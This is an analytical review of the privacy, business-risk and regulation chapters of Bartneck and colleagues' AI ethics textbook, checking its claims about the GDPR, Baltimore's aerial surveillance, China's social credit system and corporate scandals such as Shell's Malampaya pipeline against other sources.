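# Privacy, business risk and regulation in "An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI" by Christoph Bartneck and co-authors

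## The book, its authors and the terms it uses

The ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how people should build, sell and use machines that do work that once required human judgement. *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (2021), by Christoph Bartneck, Christoph Lütge, Alan Wagner and Sean Welsh, is a textbook on the subject, with twelve chapters in about 117 pages. The early chapters introduce AI and moral theory. The next chapters cover trust, liability, business risk, psychology and privacy. Later chapters discuss applications such as healthcare, self-driving cars and weapons, and a brief final chapter covers government strategy. The book is open access, so anyone may download it for free and reuse it with credit.

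Bartneck and colleagues wrote for university students, policy makers and professionals, and Springer, the publisher, tells buyers that they need no technical, legal or philosophical training. Their stated aim was to give "balanced and, at times, conflicting viewpoints" on the benefits and deficits of AI. The four authors do this unevenly. In chapter 11 they set out the arguments for and against autonomous weapons without calling for a ban or opposing one. On jobs, they cite both a forecast that automation threatens nearly half of the workforce and an estimate of 9% from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but they plainly lean towards the lower figure. On whether ethical conduct pays, they cite only studies that support their own answer.

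### Five days in Singapore

The authors produced the book in a "book sprint", a method in which a facilitator brings a group together to plan and write a whole book within days. They met at the National University of Singapore from 2 to 6 February 2019, guided by Laia Ros of the company Book Sprints. The European Commission funded the work through EPIC, an information technology partnership between Europe and Australia, Singapore and New Zealand.

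The authors kept adding to the text afterwards. Chapter 4 cites a study of racial bias in a healthcare algorithm that *Science* published in late 2019, and chapter 6 mentions the COVID-19 pandemic. The second addition left inconsistent tenses in a sentence where the authors write that before the pandemic American employment "is currently at" its lowest point in 30 years. The surrounding argument only works if they meant unemployment. Springer released the e-book on 11 August 2020 and the paperback a day later, both with the copyright year 2021.

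Most of the book describes the world of early 2019, so it is misleading that Højme (2026), in *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI (Five Years Later)*, refers to it as written in 2021. Chapter 10 covers the market for self-driving cars "as of 2019", and chapter 12 describes most governments as only beginning to look into regulating AI.

Højme still recommends the book to laypeople, students and scholars. He lists the parts most in need of revision as persuasion by AI, healthcare, self-driving cars, weapons and labour. The list omits the chapters on business risk and privacy, but he calls it non-exhaustive, so the omission is weak evidence that they are still up to date. His main complaint is that the authors do not substantiate their claim in chapter 9 that robotic replacement parts raise no ethical dilemma if they only restore a lost ability. He points to earlier literature on the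 harms of such devices and on human dignity. In the business and privacy chapters, the authors also give no source for their account of Hello Barbie, a talking doll that sent children's speech to its maker, or for the sum they say the Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP.

*Review of An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (2025), from Lviv Polytechnic National University, is more favorable. The reviewer calls the book an excellent basis for further study, likes its range of secondary sources and considers its relevance to Ukraine. The review was meant to present the book in general terms, so its praise is of limited use for judging whether a particular claim is true.

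### Who the authors are

Bartneck works on human-robot interaction, especially anthropomorphism, the habit of treating machines as if they had human feelings. He trained in industrial design and human-computer interaction. During the sprint he was an associate professor at the HIT Lab NZ, a laboratory of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. His website lists him as a professor of computer science and software engineering at the same university.

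Lütge holds a chair of business ethics at the Technical University of Munich and became director of its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in 2019. He has a background in philosophy and business informatics and sat on two of the bodies whose ethical guidelines the book presents. Wagner, an assistant professor of aerospace engineering at Pennsylvania State University, studies trust between people and robots and has worked on robots that can recognise when deception is justified. Welsh was a software engineer for telecommunications firms before he earned a doctorate in philosophy at Canterbury. He has written a monograph on machine ethics, the attempt to program machines to make moral decisions.

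Højme counts law among the group's fields, but none of the four biographies mentions legal training, which is worth remembering when the authors summarise a statute.

The chapters do not name individual authors. The research catalogues of the Technical University of Munich and Pennsylvania State University credit chapters 1 and 12 to all four men jointly. A passage on police surveillance, for example, therefore cannot be read as Bartneck's personal opinion, even though his name comes first on the cover. It may not be the firm opinion of any of the four, because Bartneck and colleagues write that the voices in the book are their own but that they also tried to represent the views of the wider AI, robotics and ethics communities.

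The references give some hints about who drafted what. Chapter 7, on psychology, cites four papers that Bartneck co-wrote. Chapter 10, on self-driving cars, cites Lütge, and chapter 6, on business, recommends him as further reading. Chapter 8, on privacy, cites nothing by any of the four. These are only hints, since colleagues in one room can easily cite each other. For Bartneck's own words a reader has to go elsewhere, for example to the interview that Erich Prem conducted with him during the sprint, which Bartneck (2019) posted under the title *Why do you think ethics is an important topic for AI and robotics?*

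### Where the three themes sit

Chapter 8 is about privacy, which is also discussed briefly elsewhere, such as in a passage on the data that self-driving cars collect. The book's main claim about privacy is that the right to it is eroding, because AI has made personal data valuable to companies that used to stay neutral in the old contest between citizens and governments.

Chapter 6 covers business risk. Bartneck and colleagues use the term "ethical risk" for the chance that a company's wrongdoing, or the appearance of it, will cost the company money through a damaged reputation, a lower share price or legal fines. They claim that companies should go beyond the legal minimum and do what is ethically desirable, and that this can be more profitable in the long run.

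Regulation and codes of ethics have no chapter of their own, so a reader has to collect the argument from seven places:

- Section 3.5 deals with the relation between ethics and law.
- Section 3.6.2 covers tests for bias in software, and mentions codes of ethics for robotics engineers.
- Section 4.3 presents five principles from AI4People, a European group on AI ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, be just, and be able to explain decisions.
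- Section 6.3 discusses safety rules, insurance and voluntary standards as ways to manage risk.
- Section 6.4 contains the authors' own call for guidelines.
- Section 10.5 describes a German code for automated driving.
- Chapter 12 surveys national strategies and international cooperation.

Section 6.4 comes closest to connecting these, with its claim that AI needs specific ethical guidelines that society has discussed, though not necessarily detailed regulation. The authors do not prefer light regulation everywhere. In chapter 7 they call public scrutiny of businesses that hold psychological data "essential", and in chapter 10 they want carmakers to have a duty to explain to drivers how to use automated systems. Such differences of emphasis can easily arise when a group writes quickly and publishes under joint authorship.

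### Data and the law on it

Bartneck and colleagues define privacy, in its most basic form, as the right not to be observed. They use "private data" and "personal data" more or less interchangeably, but in European law personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person, even if it is not secret or intimate. A photograph that someone has posted publicly is still personal data if viewers can tell who is in it, and so is a customer number that a shop can trace back to a name.

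The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a European Union law that has been in effect since May 2018. It applies to companies, public bodies and other organisations established in the EU, wherever their computers are. It also applies to organisations elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor how people behave there, which is why an American social network has to comply. It does not cover purely personal or household use, such as a private address book. A separate EU law covers police work on crime.

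An organisation may collect, store or otherwise use personal data only if it has at least one of six legal grounds:

1. The person has consented to the use for a specific purpose.
2. The organisation needs the data for a contract with the person, as a shop needs an address for a delivery.
3. A law obliges the organisation to use the data, as tax law obliges an employer to report wages.
4. The use protects someone's vital interests, for instance in a medical emergency.
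5. The organisation is carrying out a task in the public interest or exercising official authority.
6. The organisation or a third party has a legitimate interest in the use, and the interests and rights of the person do not outweigh it.

Consent is one of six grounds, and a company with a valid contract or a strong enough legitimate interest can often do without it. In chapter 8 the authors mention only consent. The GDPR sets further conditions for sensitive data, such as health records.

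National authorities enforce the regulation and can impose fines. For the most serious breaches, such as using data without any of the six grounds, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For lesser breaches, such as failing to keep proper records, it is €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €4 billion for the most serious breaches. For smaller companies the fixed sum applies, and it can exceed everything a very small firm earns in a year. The authorities must keep each fine proportionate to the breach, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a small firm would actually pay.

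### Rules without the force of law

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does for society or the environment beyond its legal duties. The examples in chapter 3 are donations, a smaller environmental footprint and work with charities to monitor conditions at suppliers. Bartneck and colleagues use CSR to explain two schools of moral theory. A deontologist judges an action by features of the action itself, such as the intention behind it, and may refuse to praise a company that donates money only to improve its image. A consequentialist judges only the results, and will approve of the same donation if it helps. In a related exercise, Bartneck and colleagues ask students how to judge a manager who makes an algorithm fairer in order to raise profits, but they do not answer the question there. The question also applies to chapter 6, which argues for ethics largely on financial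 grounds that a strict deontologist would not accept as a moral argument.

A code of ethics is a written set of principles that a profession, a company or a public body adopts without the force of law. Self-regulation means that companies set and enforce their own rules. The two often go together, but not always. The German code for automated driving is a code of ethics but not self-regulation, because it came from a committee that a federal minister had appointed, whose members included professors, carmakers and consumer organisations.

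"Soft law" is the term that needs the most care, because the authors use it more loosely than lawyers do. Lawyers commonly use it for non-binding texts that states or international bodies issue, such as recommendations and declarations. In section 3.5 it means ethical standards that companies follow because a breach would damage their reputation or share price. On this account a standard can have nearly the same effect as a statute ("hard law") even where no court could enforce it. That effect depends on people noticing a breach and caring about it. A clothing brand that sells to the public has more to fear from a scandal than a supplier that shoppers don't know, and the pressure will probably be just as uneven among AI companies.

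### What kinds of evidence the book rests on

The quality of the sourcing differs between chapters. The authors cite eight works in the text of chapter 8, of which four are articles from newspapers, magazines or technology websites and only two are papers in academic journals. They cite five journal articles for the claim in chapter 6 that ethical conduct pays. Much of the rest of that chapter describes company scandals in a few lines each.

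Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise a laboratory test and cut their emissions only during it. The case shows that software can be used to commit fraud on a large scale, but not how common such frauds are. Scandals are also a skewed sample, because they leave out companies that cheated and were never caught.

The book cites informal newspaper polls on aerial surveillance in Baltimore. Readers usually choose whether to take part in such polls, so the answers may differ from those of the city as a whole, and in particular from those of the people under the most surveillance. Wording also matters, because a question that mentions safety can draw different answers from one that mentions the police.

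Most statistical studies of companies report correlations, which show that two things tend to go together. If firms with more CSR also earn more, the CSR may have raised their profits, profitable firms may have more to spend on good works, or competent managers may produce both. Researchers can narrow down the explanations by checking which came first and by comparing similar firms, but some doubt about the cause usually remains.

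Experiments address that doubt more directly. Researchers assign participants to conditions, ideally at random, so that a difference in behaviour between the groups must come from the condition or from chance. The book's best example comes from Wagner's own field. He and his co-authors staged a fire evacuation and found that participants followed an obviously incompetent robot. The result is striking evidence of trust in machines, although people facing real smoke, with a familiar exit behind them, might behave differently.

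Legal texts are a different kind of evidence. The text of the GDPR states what an organisation must do with personal data, but it takes inspections, court records or audits to find out whether organisations comply.

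## Privacy: surveillance cases, opinion polls and the GDPR

In chapter 8, Bartneck and colleagues define privacy as a right not to be observed. They value it because it lets people make decisions without coercion, plan how to deal with others and break social norms. Citizens have long defended this right against governments, which argue that privacy hides crime and which also gain control over people by limiting privacy. Companies stayed neutral because they needed their customers' trust but also depended on governments for contracts and policy.

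"An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI" argues that the right to privacy is eroding. It says that for centuries neither citizens nor governments gained much of an advantage, because even the most authoritarian state lacked the technology to track everyone's private actions. Computers and mass storage then made it possible to record those actions, and new sensors expanded what the records could contain. Finally, AI companies found that they could use their data to test products and sell advertising, which gave them their own reason to observe people.

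The point about technology is plausible. East Germany's secret police kept files on millions of people without modern computers, but needed about 90,000 full-time staff. The claim that companies were neutral is weaker. American credit bureaus traded in personal information long before AI, and in 1970 Congress passed a law to restrain them. The chapter gives no historical source for either claim, and this part of it cites only a newspaper article about Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone for the FBI.

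### Better data and better AI

Bartneck and co-authors then consider whether AI companies need all this data. They say that AI systems learn more when they have more and better information about their users. A companion robot can adapt to its owner, and a smart home can save energy by learning when people are in. The only figure they give is from advertising, where the German online retailer Otto used targeting to cut its cost per click, the price of each click on an advertisement, by 38%.

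That is evidence of cheaper advertising, which is a narrow sense of better AI, and targeting may not explain the whole saving. OTTO's *More efficiency and transparency in real time advertising* reports gains of 55 to 75% in "key performance indicators" from software the company introduced in March 2018. The software picks users who are likely to find an advert helpful, but it also avoids expensive intermediaries between the advertiser and the website, and Otto does not separate the two effects. It also cites an estimate by the consultancy Ebiquity that only 15 cents of each euro spent on automated advertising has any promotional effect. Bartneck and colleagues suggest that targeting improves on the old complaint that advertisers waste half of their money, which is hard to square with Ebiquity's estimate. The two figures are not strictly comparable, though, because much of the missing 85 cents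 may go to intermediaries rather than to the wrong audience.

### Observation or context

A definition based on observation is easy to apply to cameras and microphones, but it works less well for information that someone has shared willingly. If a patient lets a doctor observe her and the doctor then tells her employer the diagnosis, most people would say that the doctor violated her privacy, even though the employer has not observed anyone.

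The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, offered an account that handles this case. On her view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Whether a flow is acceptable depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or for sale. A patient may tell a doctor medical facts in confidence, for example, but the doctor may not pass them on to the patient's employer. Her account also explains why a neighbour usually does no harm by seeing someone walk down the street, which a literal right not to be observed would forbid.

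One objection is that norms can follow bad practice. If everyone gets used to tracking, it may start to count as normal and therefore acceptable. Nissenbaum's answer is to test new practices against the purposes of the setting, such as health in medicine, but people can disagree about those purposes too.

Some of the best material in chapter 8 fits her account better than the definition Bartneck and his co-authors give. They warn at length about data being used for purposes that people did not intend. In one hypothetical case, a business films how older adults walk, predicts from their gait who will soon die, and tries to sell them funeral packages. The filming matters less here than how the business uses the footage.

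Højme also raises the protection of the mind. He wants the book's page on persuasive AI to take account of "neurorights", which scholars have discussed since 2017. Definitions vary, but they usually cover privacy, cognitive liberty (control over one's own thinking), mental integrity (freedom from interference with the mind) and a continuous sense of self. He also wants more than the book's single paragraph on brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect neurons to a computer. A right not to be observed would cover an implant that reads brain signals, but not one that only changes its user's mood. Højme says that persuasion by AI touches on all of these neurorights, but he does not say what any of them would require of a company.

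### Alexa, Hello Barbie and connected cars

Bartneck and colleagues use Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as their example of persistent surveillance at home. They report Amazon's assurance that the device cannot be used this way because it only wakes when someone says "Alexa", but add that hackers or intelligence agencies might get around this. Dubois and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, tested the assurance by playing television programmes to smart speakers. They found no sign of constant recording, but the speakers often woke at words that only sounded like the wake word.

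Amazon's handling of the recordings has turned out to be at least as important. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $25 million to settle American charges that it had kept children's recordings indefinitely and failed to delete them when parents asked. In March 2025 it removed a setting that had let owners of some devices stop their recordings from being sent to Amazon.

The talking doll Hello Barbie, which Mattel launched in 2015, is a poor example of constant observation, because a child had to hold down the doll's belt buckle to record anything, and a parent had to set up an account and give consent first. The book's stronger point is that girls would confide in a doll without understanding who received their words. Parents, for example, could play the conversations back. Mattel no longer sells the doll, but in June 2025 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to develop AI products.

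*An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* covers car insurance in four sentences and cites no source. It says that insurers use driving data to sort customers into risk classes, and that AI could lead to discrimination. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of recording drivers' locations as often as every three seconds and selling data on their driving to agencies that supplied insurers. The commission's final order, a year later, bars the company from giving such data to those agencies for five years. The case confirms that carmakers passed on data in ways that drivers did not expect, but not that insurers' software was biased against any group.

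### Baltimore's cameras and planes

The chapter's main example of surveillance in public is Baltimore. In 2005 the city set up CitiWatch, a network of more than 700 street cameras, and in October 2014 it began to let owners of private cameras join a database. In 2016 the police added a plane. According to the local news site Baltimore Fishbowl, it made 64 flights between 15 June and 18 August and took more than 758,000 images. The public only learned of it that August, and the police ended the flights after an outcry. Bartneck and colleagues do not mention that the plane had been out of use for more than two years by the time of the book sprint.

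The flights resumed in May 2020 and ran until October, this time with public notice and private funding. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit described how the system worked in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). The cameras photographed about 32 square miles every second, and the planes covered an estimated 90% of the city for 12 hours a day, weather permitting. Each person appeared as a single pixel. When the police asked about a murder, shooting, armed robbery or carjacking, analysts tracked the pixels to and from the scene. They noted which places these people visited, whom they met, and where the people they met came from and went.

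RAND (2021), a research organisation that evaluated the pilot, found that the aerial images were too coarse to identify anyone. But by tracking a suspect across the city, analysts could often tell when he passed a CitiWatch camera or a licence plate reader, which recorded more detail and could help identify him.

On 24 June 2021 the court ruled by eight votes to seven that the police carry out a search when they access such data, and that doing so without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The majority objected to the combined record of people's movements because the police could draw conclusions about them from it. This objection is hard to express as a right not to be observed, since any passer-by may watch a single trip down the street. A smaller panel of the same court had sided with the police seven months earlier. The ruling binds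 federal courts in Maryland and four other states.

The city had already cancelled the contract in February 2021, under a new mayor who opposed the planes. The case continued because the police still held 14.2% of the imagery, as 953,337 cropped images linked to about 200 investigations. The police had said they would delete unanalysed images after 45 days. Auditors from New York University found that the contractor kept everything indefinitely for the first three months, and most of the images after that.

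### What the Baltimore polls measured

Bartneck and colleagues cite the Baltimore polls as evidence that large parts of a population may give up privacy if they see some benefit. In informal polls by two local newspapers, 82% of respondents felt "comfortable" with the surveillance "as long as it's keeping people safe". In an online poll by one of these papers, the *Baltimore Sun*, 79% found the police department's level of secrecy acceptable.

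The book's source for both figures is the National Policing Institute's *A review of the Baltimore Police Department's use of persistent surveillance* (2017). The institute, then called the Police Foundation, had an interest in the flights it reviewed. Baltimore Fishbowl reported that the institute had helped to arrange private funding for them and got to review them in return. Still, the institute called its review limited and asked for a more rigorous evaluation before police forces used the method on a larger scale.

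Polls that people choose to answer can mislead badly even if nobody lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 residents are split evenly over the planes. Supporters feel more strongly, so 45 of the 500 in favour (9%) reply, but only 10 of the 500 against (2%) do. The newspaper then reports 82% support (45 of 55 replies) when the true figure is 50%. The bias could just as well run the other way, so a figure of 82% from such a poll is compatible with almost any level of support.

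Wording is another problem, because someone who is comfortable with surveillance "as long as it's keeping people safe" has not said whether he thinks it does. A 2019 poll had a similar weakness, since it told residents about a programme "to reduce serious crimes like murder". Baltimore Fishbowl reported that three in four were in favour. 72% still supported it after a fuller description that promised independent oversight and private funding. CBS News reported 67% support even among respondents who had privacy concerns. A pastor who supported the planes had paid for the survey with a foundation grant.

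Better surveys found a smaller majority. *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support for City's Aerial Investigation* (University of Baltimore, 2020) describes a survey of 844 residents, conducted by telephone and online that summer. The researchers deliberately contacted more people in poor neighbourhoods with high crime, and found 55% in favour, 27% against and 9% unsure. *Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Project* (Cotten, Wasileski and colleagues, 2021) reports a follow-up survey of 356 residents that spring, with 55.9% in favour and 28.1% against. The foundation that financed the flights also paid for both surveys.

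These results are more credible because the researchers chose whom to contact, but the respondents were still partly self-selected. The response rate in 2020 was 5.2%, about the same as in the invented example, and the university warned that its respondents did not fully represent the city. More residents probably supported the planes than opposed them, but there is no good evidence that four in five supported them.

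Many respondents may also have misunderstood the system the police were running. In 2020 about 45% believed that the police could identify a person from the aerial footage, and 56% believed that a plane could track people in real time. The university counted both beliefs as mistakes, which is a little harsh, because the ground cameras could help to identify people, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit noted that the contract allowed real-time tracking in emergencies if the police commissioner requested it in writing.

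*Community Perceptions, Concerns for Privacy, and Support for Law Enforcement Use* (2025), a study of 769 residents, links support for the planes to fear of crime and opinions of the police. Residents who worried more about privacy were less likely to support the planes and thought them less effective. So people may approve of surveillance because they fear crime or trust the police, rather than because they don't care about privacy.

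*How Internet Users' Privacy Concerns Have Evolved since 2002* (Anton, Earp and Young, 2010) compared surveys from 2002 and 2008 and found that concern about privacy had risen while internet use grew. The three main worries stayed the same, but respondents had become more uneasy about personalised browsing and targeted marketing. Bartneck and colleagues report this rise, yet they end the chapter by saying that many people have become ambivalent about the sharing and sale of their data. Both can be true, since people may keep using a service that worries them if they see no good alternative.

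### Who owns uploads, and whom China scores

Bartneck and colleagues state that Facebook owns the photos, messages and videos that people upload, and that it sells this data to others. The first claim is wrong. Under Facebook's terms, users keep the copyright in what they create and give the company a licence to use it. The licence is worldwide and free of charge, and Facebook may pass it on, but it is not exclusive and generally ends when the user deletes the material. The second claim is misleading. Facebook mainly sells advertisers access to an audience, so an airline can reach people who like Hawaii without receiving their names. Bartneck and colleagues describe this business correctly earlier in the chapter. These corrections do not undermine their concern that users have little control over material once they have uploaded it.

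They also write that China was extending its Social Credit System, begun in 2014, to calculate how good each citizen is, and that people with low scores might be unable to fly or send children to private schools. Vincent Brussee found no such national score in *China's Social Credit Score* (2022). The system is a patchwork of records and blacklists, much of it aimed at companies. A few cities did give residents points, mostly in small trials with modest rewards.

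The penalties, however, are real. People who refuse to obey a court judgment, often over a debt, can end up on a blacklist that stops them from buying plane tickets or paying for expensive private schools. Chinese authorities said they had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets in 2018. Many Western journalists made the same mistake about scores at the time, but Bartneck and his co-authors repeat it without citing a source. In chapter 10, they also mention a social credit score as something a self-driving car should not use to choose whom to hit.

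### Consent under the GDPR

Bartneck and co-authors write in chapter 8 that the GDPR forced companies to seek users' consent before sharing their personal data. This is wrong as a general statement, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. Consent was not a new ground in 2018 either, since a 1995 EU directive contained a similar list. The GDPR did make consent harder to obtain. People must give it freely, for a specific purpose and by a clear action, so a pre-ticked box does not count.

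The claim is closer to the truth for social networks funded by targeted advertising, though it took years to become so. Meta, the owner of Facebook, at first argued that it needed users' data to fulfil its contract with them. The Irish data protection authority rejected this in January 2023 and fined the company €390 million. That July the EU Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not rely on its legitimate interest to justify such advertising either. In November 2023 Meta began asking European users to either accept targeted advertising or pay for a version without adverts.

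Chapter 10 predicts that drivers of autonomous cars will probably accept the manufacturer's data terms simply by starting the engine. Under the same rules, that would hardly be valid consent in the EU, so a carmaker would need to ask for consent properly or rely on another legal ground.

### The burden on small organisations

"An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI" reports that critics think the GDPR backfires, because small organisations close their websites for fear of fines while large companies can easily afford to comply. The book cites no source for this view, but economists have since found some support for it.

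Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the GDPR took effect. They counted the outside firms that each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. Within a week, this number fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers.

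In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared the profits and sales of companies that were more and less exposed to the GDPR through sales to European customers, across 61 countries and 34 industries. Exposed companies lost about 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while large ones were hardly affected. These estimates could be wrong if something else affected the exposed industries in the same years.

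Neither team measured how many small organisations closed their websites, so that part of the claim remains anecdotal. The teams also did not try to put a value on the privacy people gained, and fewer trackers on a website may be what the law's supporters wanted.

### The right to an explanation

In chapter 4, Bartneck and his co-authors write that people affected by an algorithmic decision have the right to an explanation of it. They call this the "right to information" and note that its original name was the "right to explanation". The change of name makes a serious legal dispute harder to see.

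Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, pointed out that the GDPR's binding articles never mention a "right to explanation". Only the preamble mentions an explanation of a specific decision, and it guides interpretation but creates no rights by itself. The articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter et al. took to mean a general description of how a system works. A company could write such a description before making any decisions. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that information is only meaningful if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. On their reading, the articles give people a right to explanation even though they don't use the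 phrase.

On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a list of every computational step would be enough, but telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might be. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must disclose them to a court or a data protection authority, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

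The book's claim has therefore aged well, but it is too broad. The right applies to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An applicant may not have this right if a person genuinely considered the application with some help from software.

### Influence abroad and changes at home

Bartneck and his co-authors say in chapter 12 that the GDPR has influenced policy makers worldwide. They do not say that others copied it, and they expect some countries to reject its approach. Their example is California, but Brazil would have been a better one. Brazil's 2018 data protection law closely resembles the GDPR and also requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. California's law of the same year gives people rights to see and delete their data, but it mostly lets companies collect data until someone objects to its sale.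 *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, 2021) argues that other American states modelled their laws on California's rather than Europe's.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has proposed loosening the GDPR. In May 2025, in response to the complaint about small organisations, it suggested that most organisations with fewer than 750 employees should no longer have to keep detailed records of how they use data. On 19 November 2025 it proposed a larger package, the Digital Omnibus. This would let companies rely on legitimate interest, rather than consent, to train and run AI systems on personal data, subject to safeguards. Information would also no longer count as personal data for an organisation that has no realistic way to identify the person, even if another organisation could.

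Neither proposal becomes law until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopt it. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged them to reject the new definition of personal data, arguing that it would narrow the protection people now have.

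## Business risk: company scandals and studies of profit

In chapter 6, Bartneck and colleagues describe how misconduct can cost a company money through GDPR fines, damage to its reputation and a lower share price. They call the brand the most important asset of many large companies (Forbes valued Apple's at $182 billion in 2018) and warn that a falling share price can end careers or expose the company to a takeover.

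Investors sell shares after a scandal partly because they expect fines and lost customers, so adding the fall in market value to the later fines counts some of the loss twice.

### Eight kinds of risk

The chapter lists four general business risks and four ethical ones:

- **Functional:** a system fails in use, for instance because an update breaks another supplier's software.
- **Systemic:** a failure spreads through a whole system. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American shares lost about 9% of their value within 36 minutes. The authors mention traders who used AI, but US regulators traced the crash to one large automated sell order that followed a simple rule.
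- **Fraud:** Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests.
- **Safety:** a robot or self-driving car injures someone.
- **Reputational:** a product appears prejudiced, such as face recognition that works badly for women and minorities.
- **Legal:** here the authors discuss only competition law, such as the EU's fine of about $5 billion on Google in 2018.
- **Environmental:** the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's factory in Bhopal, India.
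- **Social:** isolation, inequality or conflict with local people. The example is "Google goggles", by which the authors evidently mean Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera.

This is a checklist rather than a classification, since Volkswagen's fraud would fit under at least four of the headings.

### Checking the figures

Bartneck and colleagues write that BP's share price fell from $60 to $27 in the month after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Both prices are right for BP's New York shares, but the fall took just over two months, from 20 April to 25 June 2010. The price rose to about $44 by the end of the year. Their figure of $65 billion for BP's total costs matches the company's own figure from early 2018.

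Other figures mix fines with other costs. Siemens paid about $1.6 billion (roughly €1.2 billion) to American and German authorities over its bribery, so the book's figure of €2 billion "in legal fines" is correct only if it includes items such as lawyers' fees and back taxes. For Volkswagen, chapter 6 gives a cumulative cost of $30 billion, while chapter 5 describes a similar sum, €25 billion, as fines. Most of that money went on buying back and repairing cars and compensating owners.

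The Bhopal figures are a bigger problem for the argument. By the book's numbers, the leak killed nearly 4,000 people at once and may have harmed more than half a million, and Union Carbide paid about $470 million. That is less than $1,000 for each person harmed. Deepwater Horizon killed eleven workers and cost BP well over a hundred times as much, or perhaps seventy times after inflation. What a company pays seems to depend heavily on where the victims live and which courts hear their cases, so a manager who considered only money would take more care in the Gulf of Mexico than in India.

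None of these disasters involved AI. They show that misconduct can be ruinously expensive for companies, and there is no reason to think AI companies are exempt. But they don't show how often an AI company would get caught or how much it would lose. An oil spill can be on television for months, whereas someone denied a loan by a biased program may never learn of the bias.

### Shell's pipeline in the Philippines

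The longest case in the chapter is Malampaya, a gas project that Shell began to build in 1998. According to Bartneck and colleagues, Shell had three possible routes for the pipeline. The cheapest ran mainly over land and would have threatened an area rich in wildlife. A direct underwater route would have cost more and crossed waters that were holy to an indigenous people, who had no legal claim to them. Shell chose a longer underwater route around an island, which added about $30 million to the cost, although no law required it. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, is supposed to have calculated in 2007 that this route was the most economical, because lawsuits would have delayed the others.

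That is not what the institute calculated. Herz, La Vina and Sohn (2007), in *Development Without Conflict*, confirm that there were three routes and that Shell rejected the one across the island of Mindoro and the one through the waters of the Tagbanua people. They do not compare the total costs of the routes. They compare what Shell spent on winning the consent of local communities with what it saved by avoiding delays:

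| Item | Millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost of consultation, compensation and changed plans | 6 |
| Saved by finishing the platform's concrete base three months early | 36 |
| Contractual penalties avoided | 10–30 |
| Delays in laying the pipeline avoided | 4–6 |
| Total saved | 50–72 |

The total cost of $6 million cannot include a $30 million detour. The largest saving is also unrelated to the route, because Shell built the concrete base in a dry dock at Sitio Agusuhin, on another island. Without that saving, the remaining savings are $14 to $36 million, so the detour would have paid for itself only if they were near the top of that range.

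Even the $36 million is a generous estimate. Shell had expected opposition to delay it by 10 to 15 days, but Herz and colleagues credit good relations for the base being a full three months early. Efficient engineering could explain much of that time.

The $30 million may come from Pies, von Winning and colleagues (2010), in *Sustainability in the Petroleum Industry*, which the book cites for the case. That figure is hard to reconcile with Herz and colleagues' statement that the chosen route was three times more expensive than the others. If both figures were right, the cheaper routes would have cost about $15 million each, which is implausibly little for some 500 kilometres of mostly undersea pipeline. Perhaps both refer only to the stretch that Shell moved.

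The calculation was also less independent than the book suggests. Herz and colleagues disclose that Shell funded other work at the institute, though not this report, and their notes show that they based the costs and savings on interviews with Shell's managers.

Two legal details also need correcting. The Tagbanwa of Coron (the spelling varies) filed the country's first formal claim to "ancestral waters" in 1993, according to *3-D Mapping* (2010), published by ANGOC, a coalition of Asian land rights groups. The government granted the claim in June 1998, but only up to 100 metres from the shore. The rejected route may have run outside that strip, so the book could be right that the law did not protect those waters, but it is misleading to say simply that the Tagbanwa had no claim. Shell's consultation was also not purely voluntary, because from 1996 a company had to show "social acceptability"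 to get an environmental licence, although that did not yet strictly mean consent.

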